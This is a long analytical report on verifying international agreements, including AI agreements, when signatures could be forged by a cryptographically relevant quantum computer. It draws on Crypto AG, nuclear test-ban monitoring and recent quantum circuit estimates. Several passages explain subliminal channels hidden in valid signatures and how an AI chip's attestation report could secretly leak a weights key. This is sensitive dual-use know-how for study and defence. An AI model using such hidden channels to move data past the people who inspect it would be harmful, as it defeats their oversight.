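*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), published in the Washington Post, tells the story of Crypto AG, which sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The Daily Herald also ran the article, under the title *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. Crypto AG's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed in 1951 to sell his best models only to countries that the US approved. In 1967 the company released an electronic machine whose workings the NSA had designed, and in 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company for about $5.75 million. The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

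Crypto AG's rigged machines produced a stream of characters that looked random but repeated often enough for the NSA to find the pattern. Friendly governments got secure versions. At times in the 1980s, the company's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

The NSA read President Sadat's messages to Cairo during the 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel. A state with a CRQC could do much the same to a delegation negotiating an AI agreement. During the Iran hostage crisis, according to the NSA's director at the time, the agency could answer about 85% of President Carter's questions about how Tehran was reacting. It also intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages during the Iran–Iraq War and could read 80 to 90% of Iran's traffic. The Soviet Union and China suspected Crypto AG's Western ties and never bought its machines.

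Other governments shared the advantage. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) revealed that Denmark, Sweden, West Germany, the Netherlands and France had been allied in code-breaking since the 1970s. They exchanged details of the weakened Crypto algorithms, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation with commentary. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service learned the secret in 1993 and later read messages with American consent. At least seven countries' services therefore knew about the weak machines, and most customers kept using them.

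### What suspicious customers did

Syria complained about its machines in the 1970s, and a Crypto AG engineer, Peter Frutiger, fixed them on his own initiative. The NSA noticed that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages, and the company fired Frutiger in 1977.

Argentina suspected its Crypto AG machines after losing the Falklands War in 1982. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician secretly working for the CIA and the BND, who blamed an outdated speech scrambler and called the main product unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying. The two agencies, which owned the company, had prepared for such scrutiny by requiring that the hidden weaknesses pass the usual statistical tests and look like mistakes if anyone found them.

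Iran became suspicious in 1986, when President Reagan publicly described messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin about the bombing of a disco. Libya, like Iran, used Crypto machines, and Reagan gave no cover source of the kind that had protected Ultra. Iran did not act until 1992, when it arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing of the rigging. It released him after nine months for $1 million, which the BND secretly paid, and resumed buying from Crypto almost at once. Miller reports that at least six other countries cancelled or suspended contracts after the resulting publicity, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia.

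Switzerland had an earlier chance to find the truth in 1977, when a former head of research at Crypto AG told the federal police that the company belonged to German and American intelligence and built in weaknesses on their orders. According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, army signals specialists needed a machine that the company had sold abroad and did not get one until 1982. A year later they reported that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, though the circuits did not match the manual. Two of the company's own engineers, however, concluded that they could break one model by comparing 100 characters of encrypted text with the original.

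The police investigated again in 1994 and questioned Bühler and 20 others, only two of whom could describe any tampering. Swiss foreign intelligence already knew about the tampering but did not tell the political leadership, and the police dropped the case. Withholding that knowledge was in practice an equities decision, made by a handful of officials who wanted to read the same messages.

Attribution is much firmer for Crypto AG than for Flame or Juniper. Miller worked from a 96-page CIA history finished in 2004 and an oral history that German officials compiled in 2008, and neither government disputed that the documents were authentic. GPDel obtained the CIA history separately and had no doubt that it was genuine, but found errors in what it said about Switzerland. However, the people who ran the operation shaped both accounts, and the press has published only excerpts. The CIA history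 also stops in the mid-1990s, and the evidence for later years comes mostly from interviews with officials.

### How far the comparison with chip makers goes

Crypto AG's customers thought they were buying from a neutral country, whereas NVIDIA is known to be American. A rival of the US would therefore be wary from the start, as the Soviet Union and China were of Crypto AG. But Iran and Argentina bought more machines despite their suspicions, and a state that needs leading AI chips has fewer suppliers to choose from than those two countries had.

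A chip maker would also be harder to catch than Crypto AG in some respects. Crypto AG's weakness was in its machines, where a curious engineer could find it. A chip maker that signed a false certificate for its government would not have to alter its chips, so a buyer who took one apart would find nothing wrong. The evidence would be in the company's signing records and the memories of a few employees. Crypto AG had more than 250 staff by the mid-1970s, and very few of them knew who owned it. There is no public evidence that NVIDIA or AMD has done anything similar.

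GPDel concluded that the Swiss government could not responsibly buy encryption equipment from foreign suppliers, because it could inspect and influence designs only at firms that developed and built them in Switzerland. Few countries could apply that rule to AI chips. Buying from domestic firms does not guarantee secure equipment either, because a second Swiss company, Omnisec, sold weak devices to Swiss federal agencies, though the defence ministry eventually found and fixed the problem.

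### Which operations come to light

Ordinary security checks exposed none of these operations. Windows accepted Flame's signature, an accredited laboratory certified ScreenOS without noticing that its second generator never ran, and Swiss specialists could not decide whether the Crypto machine was secure. The operations came to light when spyware was found on infected computers, source code was reviewed and histories were leaked.

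Like the declassified record, these cases are weak evidence of how long a secret of this kind usually lasts. If ten operations began in the same year, and five were exposed within five years while the other five stayed secret for forty, researchers would know only about the first five after a decade. They might conclude that such secrets rarely last long. Crypto AG shows that some last much longer, but it became public largely because someone leaked the documents.

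Forgery with a CRQC would be even less likely to appear in such a sample, because it requires no altered product and leaves no mark in the signature. None of the three operations was meant to deceive an inspector. Flame's makers forged a signature to get into computers, and the owners of Crypto AG wanted to read messages.

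## How nuclear test monitoring authenticated data from a rival's territory

Engineers working on nuclear test bans have had to design monitoring systems for states that expect each other to cheat. A test ban is easier to enforce with seismometers inside the countries that might test, because a small underground explosion may be too weak to detect from abroad. But these seismometers stand on a rival's territory and send their data over its lines. Sandia National Laboratories, which helps develop US nuclear weapons, began working on this problem around 1970. Much of the published account comes from Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician there.

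Simmons summed up the work in 1988 in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. He calls the country with the instrument on its soil the host, and the country that wants the data the monitor. They correspond to the prover and the verifier in an AI agreement. The monitor fears that the host will replace the record of an explosion with one from a quiet day, while the host fears that the monitor's sealed instrument will send home other intelligence along with the seismic data.

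### Encryption, shared keys and signatures

The simplest protection is to have the instrument encrypt everything it sends with a secret key shared only with the monitor. The host then cannot forge a message that decrypts to sensible data. But the host cannot read the messages either, so it would have to let a foreign instrument send unreadable reports out of the country.

Another method lets the host read the data and uses the secret key only to show that nobody has changed them. In an example from Simmons (1985), *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the instrument adds 16 zeros to 48 bits of data and encrypts the resulting 64-bit block. The monitor decrypts the block and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeros. A host that invented a block without knowing the key would succeed about once in 65,536 tries.

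After each message arrives, the monitor gives the host the key so that the host can see what the block contained, and the instrument uses a new key for the next message. If the monitor released the key earlier, the host could use it to encrypt false data. The host therefore has to let each message out before checking it, and Simmons warned that this might be too great a risk with a long message.

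Neither method would convince a third country, because the monitor also has the secret key. If the monitor showed the United Nations a record of an explosion, the host could claim the monitor had forged it.

With public-key cryptography, the instrument signs with a private key, and the host has the matching public key from the start. The host can check each message before letting it leave but cannot forge one. *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (Omura, 1990) describes a version in which a tamper-proof module inside the seismometer signs each block of data, which then goes to both countries and perhaps to the United Nations. But if the monitor built the module, it may have kept a copy of the private key, so the host can disown an incriminating record. The monitor could also disown a record by leaking its own key and claiming that anybody could have made the signature.

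In 1988, Simmons proposed chaining two or more authentication systems together, so that each party would have to trust only the part it contributed. The host, the monitor and perhaps a neutral country could each supply a module, and a record would count only if every module had authenticated it. The parties could then forge a record undetected only if they all colluded. A party could not discredit old records by leaking its own key, because the other parties' authentication would remain. Simmons concluded that the problem now had a complete technical solution.

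The last column of this table is an inference from the mathematics that each method uses.

| Method | Can the host check a message before it leaves? | Who could forge a record? | Could a third country trust it? | Would a CRQC break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt everything with a shared key | No | The monitor | No | No |
| Shared-key authentication, with the key released later | No | The monitor, and the host once it has the key | No | No |
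| Public-key signature | Yes | The monitor, if it kept the private key | Only if it trusts the monitor | Yes |
| Chain with a part from each party | Yes | Only all the parties together | Yes | Yes, if every part uses RSA or elliptic curves |

The older shared-key methods would withstand a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), but hosts and third countries had good reason to reject them. Public-key signatures solved this political problem but made the evidence depend on the difficulty of factoring or discrete logarithms. Chaining the parties' modules does not remove this dependence. If every module uses such signatures, the holder of a CRQC can compute all the private keys without colluding with anyone. A chain would be stronger if one part used a shared-key code, and some such codes are secure against any computer.

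### How a valid signature can carry a secret message

In 1983 Simmons showed that a message can pass every check the host country makes and still contain hidden information. Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, retell the story he used to explain this. Two prisoners in separate cells are allowed to exchange letters through the warden, who reads them all. To plan an escape, they hide a message in the part of each letter that proves who wrote it. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. In a test ban, the host country corresponds to the warden, and the instrument and the monitor correspond to the prisoners.

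His simplest version hides one bit. The instrument has two secret encryption keys, though the host believes it has only one. The host's public key correctly decrypts messages encrypted with either. The instrument uses one secret key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The host decrypts the message, finds the seismic data it expected and lets it through. The monitor knows both secret keys, so it can encrypt the same data with each and see which result matches the message. This slightly weakens the authentication because twice as many blocks are acceptable. In the earlier example, an invented block would succeed once in 32,768 tries instead of once in 65,536.

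Simmons used ElGamal signatures, a forerunner of ECDSA, to show that digital signatures can hide much more. A toy version uses the prime 23 and the base 5. If the instrument's private key is 7, its public key is 17, the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23.

To sign the message 21, the instrument uses 3, the number it is secretly sending, where it should use a random number. The first half of the signature is the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10. The second half is a number *y* for which 7 × 10 + 3*y* leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 22. This gives *y* = 13, because 70 + 39 = 109 = 4 × 22 + 21. The signature is therefore (10, 13).

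The host checks that 17¹⁰ × 10¹³ and 5²¹ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 14, so the signature is valid. The monitor knows the private key, 7, so it can solve the equation for the number the instrument used, which is 3. An honest instrument that picked 3 at random would have produced the same signature, so the host can't tell whether the number was random or chosen deliberately.

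In a scheme of realistic size, the hidden message can be as long as the open one. The monitor needs the private key to read the hidden message, and with that key it could also forge the instrument's signatures. Simmons found a similar channel in a faster signature scheme, but the mathematician John Pollard broke that scheme within a week of Simmons's presentation.

Simmons linked his discovery to a US plan to move missiles around a field of 1,000 silos. Signed messages from the silos were meant to let the Soviet Union count the missiles without finding them. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify any one silo, defeating the purpose. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the US never used the system, which Simmons attributed to its high cost. The blog had carried requests for an explanation of how the hidden channel in that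 design would have worked for more than two years, but no reader had provided one. The mathematics of subliminal channels is therefore much better established than the missile story.

AI chips could have the same weakness, which would give a state that runs foreign chips the same reason to worry as a country with a foreign seismometer. Anyone who knows a chip's ECDSA private key *d* can recover the random number used in a signature, *k* = (*h* + *rd*)/*s*. On a 384-bit curve, *k* is large enough to hold a 256-bit AES key, so a single attestation report could leak the key that protects a model's weights. There is no public evidence that any chip maker has leaked keys this way.

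A CRQC would make such a channel easier to use. Even if the chip maker had destroyed its copies of the chips' private keys, a government with a CRQC could compute a chip's key from its certificate and read the message hidden in the chip's reports. A suspicious buyer with a CRQC could also recover *k*, but if the chip had encrypted the hidden message, *k* would still look random.

Some signature schemes leave no room for a hidden message. For example, some forms of RSA allow only one valid signature for each message, so the signer can't hide information in the choice of signature. Desmedt proposed authentication and signature systems that provably contain no subliminal channel, and treaty verification was one of the intended uses. But a host would have to insist on such a design before accepting the instruments, and the attestation keys in today's AI chips use ordinary ECDSA, which allows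 many valid signatures for each message.

### How test-ban stations sign their data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has not entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a monitoring network. Pérez Campos (2025), in *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System*, counts 170 seismic stations, 60 for low-frequency sound in the air, 11 for sound in the oceans and 80 for radioactive particles and gases. These stations and 16 laboratories are spread across 89 countries. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years*, 307 of the 321 stations were collecting data in September 2025, and the network was sending 36 gigabytes a day to Vienna.

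A Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), recommended public-key authentication for a treaty with many members. With a shared key, every country that wanted to check the data would need a copy and could then use it to forge data.

In *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, Crawford and Chadwick describe how an unnamed body that closely resembles the CTBTO set up its digital signatures from 1999. Several governments did not want to spread encryption technology, so they preferred the US Digital Signature Standard because, unlike RSA, it could sign but not encrypt. A team of observers watches each station generate its keys and sends the public key to a central office in signed messages. Several officials must agree before the office issues a certificate, so that no single person or country can introduce a false key.

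These precautions protect against dishonest officials but not against a CRQC. Its holder could compute the central office's key and issue certificates without any official's involvement.

The CTBTO has already changed its signature algorithm once. *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, a 2019 CTBTO poster by Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues, explains that the original system used the hash function SHA-1 and keys of up to 1,024 bits, both of which had become too weak. In 2018 the organisation deployed ECDSA at several stations, including ones in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine. Other stations may have switched earlier, since Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) already describes ECDSA signatures. Cryptographers had published a serious attack on SHA-1 in 2005, 13 years before the 2018 deployment.

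In April 2026 the CTBTO held a course for station operators on generating keys and installing certificates, so the stations still rely on public-key signatures, probably ECDSA in most cases.

A station creates its private key inside a small security device and signs its data in short blocks, called frames. The data centre in Vienna and centres in member states check the signatures, and the Vienna centre excludes data with failed signatures from event detection. A host country can already stop its station's data by cutting the line, but the gap would attract attention. With a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), it could instead forge signed data showing no event, which would leave no gap.

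The stations also check signatures on the commands they receive, such as an instruction to start a calibration. The holder of a CRQC could forge a signed command, even to a station in another country, and perhaps disturb the station's measurements when it suited them. The station's operators might notice an unscheduled calibration, however.

The holder would gain almost nothing by reading the data here, because the test-ban system shares it with all members. Reading would matter more at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Coram, Hymel and colleagues warn in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, a Sandia paper for an IAEA conference, that an adversary who could merely view monitoring messages might weaken the inspectors' ability to check what an operator has declared.

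Neither the CTBTO nor the IAEA seems to have published a plan for replacing these signatures with post-quantum ones. Two outside researchers from Moscow, Mukhortova and Afonin, raised the subject at the CTBTO's 2025 conference. In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, they compare ways of protecting readings that inspectors send from their tablets. They note that shared-key codes resist quantum attack, whereas signatures do so only if they use post-quantum schemes. They still recommend signatures for critical evidence, and shared-key codes for routine data. Unless those signatures were post-quantum, the most important evidence would be less protected against a CRQC than the routine data.

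### Why forging a seismic record might not work

Sandia National Laboratories describes signatures as half of the system. The other half is geophysical and involves watching each station's background signal for sudden changes and comparing its data with data from the rest of the network.

Suppose B holds a CRQC and carries out a nuclear test. It can sign a false record for its own station, but a station 3,000 kilometres away records the first seismic waves about six minutes later. B could compute that station's private key too, but it would have to replace the data on a line in another country, where the operators may have their own copy of the original. The false record from B's own station would have to include the distant earthquakes that other stations recorded at the same time, so B would probably edit the real record and replace only the minutes that contain the explosion.

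This could work for a test so small that only stations inside B could detect it. A monitor most needs instruments in the host country for tests like these, and signatures matter most for them because there is the least other evidence.

Crawford and Chadwick reach a similar conclusion about trust in general. They attribute it to the large number of sites, countries, people and types of sensor involved, all of which the organisation had before it began signing data, rather than to the signatures themselves.

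The network's history does not show that the signatures would withstand an attack by a determined state. The network has detected fewer than a dozen tests since 1996, and India, Pakistan and North Korea announced theirs. No host is publicly known to have tried to pass off false data as genuine.

### Stations and AI chips

The test-ban network has 321 stations, whereas NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service alone covers more than 100,000 chips. Having so few stations makes their keys easier to break one by one, but also much easier to replace. If the stations use 256-bit keys and each takes 18 minutes to break, as Babbush and colleagues estimate for a superconducting machine, whoever held the machine could break 307 of them in just under four days. Miljanovic and colleagues give a price of 56 euros for one type of security device that stations can use, so equipping every station would cost about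 18,000 euros, not counting the visits. The new devices would need to support post-quantum signatures, but the seismometers could stay, whereas in many AI chips the identity key is part of the chip.

Arms-control engineers can also design an instrument around the need for trust. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) developed a protocol in which a monitoring device signs all data at the source and numbers every message. Tampering with the device's enclosure destroys the private key. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2014) describes another device, the Red Box, which combines secret and public keys so that a host can review the data, and even remove sensitive parts, without making the monitor doubt the rest. An AI chip, by contrast, has to be fast and cheap enough to sell to thousands of customers, and its maker chooses the security features mainly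 for them.

The contrast is only partial, since many test-ban stations use commercial digitisers, the units that turn a sensor's signal into numbers. A tamper-proof enclosure would not stop a CRQC either. Pierson and Robertson call systems that depend on a secret key "brittle", because they fail completely once an adversary has the key. They distinguish secrets from information that can safely be public as long as nobody alters it, such as a public key. A public key no longer fits that description if an adversary has a CRQC, which can derive the private key from it.

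The greatest disadvantage of AI chips for verification is the lack of independent physical evidence. An underground explosion sends waves through the ground to instruments in other countries, and it may release radioactive gases that drift across borders. A training run's power use reveals little about the purpose of the computing, and no station in a neighbouring country can check a chip's signed report that it ran permitted code.

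## Whether a state could build the machine unnoticed

A state can deceive its rivals with a CRQC only if it can build one without their noticing. In *When a Quantum Computer Is Able to Break Our Encryption* (2023), Parker, a physicist at RAND, argued that this was extremely unlikely for four reasons. A secret project would have to get ahead of a well-funded industry, and the few people able to do the work are well known. The machine might also draw 125 megawatts, and easier commercial uses would probably arrive before code-breaking.

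In 2019 Google was keeping quiet about a forthcoming paper on the first quantum computer to beat the fastest supercomputer at a mathematical problem. A NASA employee accidentally leaked a draft by posting it on a public website. It stayed up for only a few hours, but most experts had read it by the time Google published the paper.

Parker's worst case was a machine that ran for many years against targets who suspected nothing. He thought that once people considered a cryptographically relevant quantum computer plausible, most vulnerable organisations would rush to adopt post-quantum cryptography. A state that relies on chips with elliptic-curve keys burned into them could not switch quickly, so even a year or two of secrecy would matter for AI verification.

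### Power and space

A 125-megawatt machine would use a significant fraction of the output of a typical coal-fired power station. Parker accepted that a national government might be able to hide one, though not easily. At the time, the standard estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was 20 million physical qubits. If Parker's figure assumed about that many, each qubit would account for roughly 6 watts.

On 31 March 2026 two teams published designs for much smaller machines. Babbush and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. They assumed that each qubit connects only to its nearest neighbours and that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong, which is in line with Google's existing processors. At 6 watts per qubit, the machine would draw about 3 megawatts, less than half of what 10,000 H100 chips use. A state could run it in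 an ordinary data centre without its power use looking unusual.

Cain and colleagues, most of them at the start-up Oratomic, cut the number of physical qubits needed to between about 10,000 and 26,000 by using atoms held in place by laser beams. The beams can bring distant atoms together, which allows much more compact error correction. The memory in their design needs only about three physical qubits for each reliable one, whereas Google's design needs about 400 overall. The smaller machines are much slower.

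| Design | Physical qubits | Time to break one 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting (Babbush and colleagues) | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Neutral atoms, fastest (Cain and colleagues) | About 26,000 | 10 days |
| Neutral atoms, balanced (Cain and colleagues) | 11,961 | 264 days |
| Neutral atoms, smallest (Cain and colleagues) | 9,739 | About 900 days (calculated from their formula) |

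An atomic machine would probably fit in a large laboratory. At the usual spacing of several micrometres, 26,000 atoms cover an area about a millimetre across, and lasers, vacuum chambers and electronics would take up nearly all the space. Laser power need not grow in proportion to the number of atoms. In current experiments, the gate laser does useful work only about 0.1% of the time, and Cain and colleagues suggest steering its beam to other atoms the rest of the time.

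A superconducting machine would be bulkier because its qubits work only near absolute zero. If each refrigerator held 1,000 qubits, the machine would need 500 refrigerators, which would fill a large hall.

Parker's point about power is therefore much weaker if the new designs work, but nobody has built either one. Experimenters have run error-corrected computations on up to about 500 atoms and have trapped 6,100 without computing with them. The running times also assume the machine can check for errors every millisecond, but a recent experiment took several milliseconds per check.

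Oratomic warned that progress towards a CRQC "may not be externally visible", according to the consultant Marin Ivezic's essay *The Coming CRQC Blackout*. The company reasoned that the remaining work consists of many small gains in architecture, control and software, rather than dramatic growth in hardware that outsiders could see.

### Whether commercial uses would come first

Parker cited an estimate that modelling a catalyst for capturing carbon dioxide from the air would take only 20% as many qubits as Shor's algorithm. He inferred that companies would announce useful machines before anyone could break codes. A state that got ahead of them and used its machine only for spying would also give up billions of dollars in revenue.

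That gap may have closed, and it is no longer clear which use will come first. The estimate for RSA-2048 has since fallen to 1 million superconducting qubits, and Google's design for elliptic curves needs about half that number. Estimates for chemistry have fallen too. But Babbush and colleagues point out that researchers have published far more work on RSA and chemistry than on elliptic curves, so attacks on elliptic curves may have more room to improve.

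Even if chemistry does come first, it could help a state hide code-breaking. A machine that models catalysts can also run Shor's algorithm if it has enough reliable qubits, so the state would need to hide only the code-breaking jobs. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson considers a small-scale version, in which hackers submit published code-breaking circuits to quantum computers that companies rent out online. A government could do this more easily on a machine at its own national laboratory.

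Parker could reply that a publicly known machine of that size would frighten everyone into upgrading their cryptography. That is probably right for internet traffic, but chips already installed in data centres would keep their old keys.

### Competition from industry

By 2023 American quantum start-ups had raised more than $1.2 billion, and no company had a clear technical lead. Parker thought that a secret project would need enormous resources to stay ahead of the start-ups, and that companies would eventually have to describe their machines in some detail to attract customers.

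The competition has since intensified. Oratomic launched the day it published its estimate, and its press release, *Oratomic Launches to Build Utility-scale Quantum Computers* (The Quantum Insider, 2026), describes its founders as pioneers of neutral-atom technology. In April 2026 Scott Aaronson wrote that hardware experts he trusts believe a code-breaking machine "ought to be possible by around 2029" (*Scott Aaronson Sounds the Alarm*, 2026). Craig Gidney, who devised the improvement behind Google's estimate, is more cautious. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he puts the chance of a CRQC within years at more than 10% but not more than 50%. If several companies are that close together, a state that finished first might have the only machine for just a year or two.

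A state doesn't have to compete with its own companies, because it can recruit one or order it to keep quiet. Since September 2024, US export rules have required American laboratories to get a licence before sharing controlled quantum technology with citizens of certain countries, even inside the US. Babbush and colleagues expect companies to become less open as their machines approach commercial value. They also think a latecomer might catch up quickly, perhaps with stolen designs. Competition is a good reason to doubt that an isolated government laboratory could get far ahead, but it is much weaker evidence against a leading company finishing the work in secret for its government.

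### The pool of experts

Parker also argued that a secret project would need world-class researchers, whose colleagues would notice if many of them changed jobs or stopped publishing. He compared this to the Manhattan Project. He expected the argument to weaken as the industry grew and companies kept more of their work private.

The argument still has some force for hardware. Few people have run error-corrected computations on hundreds of qubits, and a state would need many such people. The expertise needed to design circuits for Shor's algorithm is now much less rare, as Google found when it tried to keep its designs secret.

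### How Google's hidden circuits came out

Around the middle of 2025, Gidney found a way to add elliptic-curve points on a quantum computer using far fewer computing resources. Point addition accounts for most of the computation needed to break an elliptic-curve key, and he estimated that his method reduced the resources needed for the attack tenfold. He had published similar improvements before, but this time people objected that the details might help attackers more than defenders.

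As a compromise, Google decided to publish the number of qubits and gates along with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had also consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to take the same approach.

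Google wrote a program that takes a secret circuit, runs it on 9,024 random inputs, checks each answer and counts the qubits and gates. The inputs were derived from a hash of the circuit so that Google could not pick easy ones. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have about one chance in 8,000 of passing every test. Other software then produced a short proof that the program had run to completion on some circuit within the stated limits. Anyone could check this proof without seeing the circuit.

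Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company used flaws in the proof's software to forge a proof within about two weeks. Google's program did not check that every instruction in the circuit was valid, and some invalid instructions performed Toffoli gates that the program did not count. The program also allowed a gate to use the same qubit as both input and output, which let the company erase qubits. A real quantum circuit cannot do this with such a gate.

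The forged circuit used almost 6 million Toffoli gates, but its proof gave the number as zero. The circuit used 1,164 qubits, 11 fewer than the limit for Google's smaller circuit. Google's original checking software accepted the proof. Google has fixed the errors in the software, which did not affect its own results. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs do not remove the need for trust, because people who no longer have to trust the scientists must now trust the software.

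The circuits themselves stayed secret for about two months. On 1 June, Schrottenloher, of the French research institute Inria, published circuits with about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

Schrottenloher's main improvement is to division, the part of adding two points that uses the most computing resources. The usual method is Euclid's algorithm, which takes many small steps and needs a lot of working space, because a quantum computer cannot simply discard intermediate results. Schrottenloher's circuit runs the algorithm on one pair of numbers and records only which kind of step it took each time. It then repeats those steps on a second pair to get the answer. According to Gidney, Google's team had explained the key technique in a paper about a different quantum algorithm four months before its announcement, and Schrottenloher had read that paper.

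Other people soon improved on Google's result. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, submitted improved circuits, which a program checked. Many of the organisers and leading contributors came from blockchain companies. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates in one point addition. By 26 July the contestants had cut it from 10.75 billion to about 1.5 billion, half of Google's 3 billion.

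The contest's task was slightly easier than Google's because it supplied one of the two points as ordinary data. Long and colleagues therefore adapted the winning circuit for a full attack. The adapted version scores about 2 billion, still a third below Google's. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) presents another open circuit, with 1,419 qubits and about 1.36 million Toffoli gates. Google's published limits for its faster circuit, counted the same way, are 1,441 qubits and 2.3 million gates.

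These improvements could make a machine more dangerous without any visible change. Without buying anything, the owner of the 11,961-atom machine in the table could switch to the adapted contest circuit and break a key in roughly 150 days instead of 264, if the average time per gate stayed the same.

### Partial secrecy and total silence

Gidney concluded that researchers "should just publish openly". Google's announcement that it had a better circuit attracted many more people to a small field and let them know that a solution existed. Gidney also noted the more sinister risk that, in a world with working CRQCs, criminals and spies would learn from a zero-knowledge proof whom to threaten for the secret.

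In early 2026, Aaronson suggested that quantum researchers should discuss whether to keep publishing estimates of this kind. The cryptographer Nadia Heninger largely persuaded him that they should keep publishing. She told him that her field had argued about this for decades and had decided in favour of publishing, often after a delay of about 90 days to allow repairs.

Ivezic thinks governments and company lawyers will draw the opposite lesson. Schrottenloher knew that a better circuit existed and how good it was, and he had the team's earlier papers to work from. A laboratory that announces nothing doesn't give its rivals that help. On this reading, the episode shows only that partial secrecy fails, so institutions that want to keep a secret will say nothing at all.

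The dates partly support Ivezic's reading. Nobody is known to have matched Gidney's circuit in the nine months or so before Google announced it, and Schrottenloher matched it two months after the announcement. But this is only one case, and Google's paper explaining the key technique was public for only the last four of those months.

Neither reading is much evidence about whether a state could hide a machine, because one person can design a circuit at a desk. Anyone with a quantum computer can now download good circuits, so a state building a CRQC in secret has less to invent and needs fewer specialists. Open publication also helps relying states judge the danger.

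### Discoveries that stayed secret

Ivezic offers two precedents for long secrecy. At GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, James Ellis had the idea of public-key cryptography around 1970. Clifford Cocks devised what became RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson worked out a form of Diffie–Hellman key exchange soon afterwards. GCHQ kept all of this classified until December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

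The other precedent is differential cryptanalysis, which IBM kept secret from 1974 at the NSA's request. IBM had used its knowledge of the method to strengthen the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American standard cipher of the time. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method in the late 1980s, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that the company had known about it and kept it secret. The substitution tables that IBM had strengthened were public all along, but outsiders could not work out what they revealed.

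A secret can last much longer than the advantage it gives. GCHQ stayed silent for more than 20 years, but academics had published the same ideas by 1977, about four years after Cocks's discovery. IBM and the NSA kept their lead for well over a decade. Both discoveries were much easier to hide than a CRQC would be, because they were ideas that a few people could keep secret, while a quantum computer needs engineers, suppliers and a building.

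### When silence gives a secret away

The atomic bomb is closer in scale. In 1939 physicists published their results on nuclear fission. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and did not publish the result. American physicists also began withholding their papers that year.

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. He could infer from the gap in the journals that the subject had become secret, but not how far the Americans had got. Soviet spies provided much better information about American progress.

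In *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, Aaronson compared quantum researchers to Frisch and Peierls. He predicted that people who estimate the resources needed to break real cryptosystems would at some point stop publishing, and added that "for all we know, that point may have been passed already". He returned to the comparison after the March 2026 papers, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, but reported that the cryptographers and security experts he most respects objected strongly and told him that the right course was to publish.

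Researchers have not generally stopped publishing so far, since new circuits were still appearing in September 2026. A withdrawal from publication would probably be patchier than the one Flyorov saw. One laboratory might stop publishing on one line of research while its staff continued to publish on chemistry, and outsiders could not tell whether it had found nothing or was forbidden to publish its results.

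### Chinese programmes

According to Ivezic, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote in November 2025 that it works on the assumption that China is pushing hard to build a CRQC and hiding the location of its leading programmes on purpose. This is a planning assumption, not evidence that China has a machine or is close to one.

Ivezic adds some facts that make concealment plausible. Chinese institutions hold the passports of some leading scientists, and in 2020 China put quantum encryption technology on its list of restricted exports. Some analysts have suggested that Chinese publications run 18 to 24 months behind the real work, but Ivezic could not verify the figure. A lag that long would be about equal to the head start a state might expect to have over industry.

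Public claims of success are also unreliable. In December 2022, Chinese researchers published a method they said could break RSA with a small quantum computer and an ordinary one. The National Interest's *If China Cracked U.S. Encryption, Why Would It Tell Us?* (2023) gave experts' reasons for doubting the method and argued that a government that had broken RSA would not give up its advantage by publishing. But a government might publish a false claim to make rivals overestimate its abilities.

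### Signals a relying state could look for

A signal is useful only if it is much more likely when a secret machine exists than when none does. Suppose analysts put the chance that a rival has a CRQC at 5%, and learn that it has bought a large number of specialised refrigerators. If a state with a secret machine would make such a purchase 90% of the time, and a state with only an open research programme would make it 45% of the time, the analysts should raise their estimate only to about 10%.

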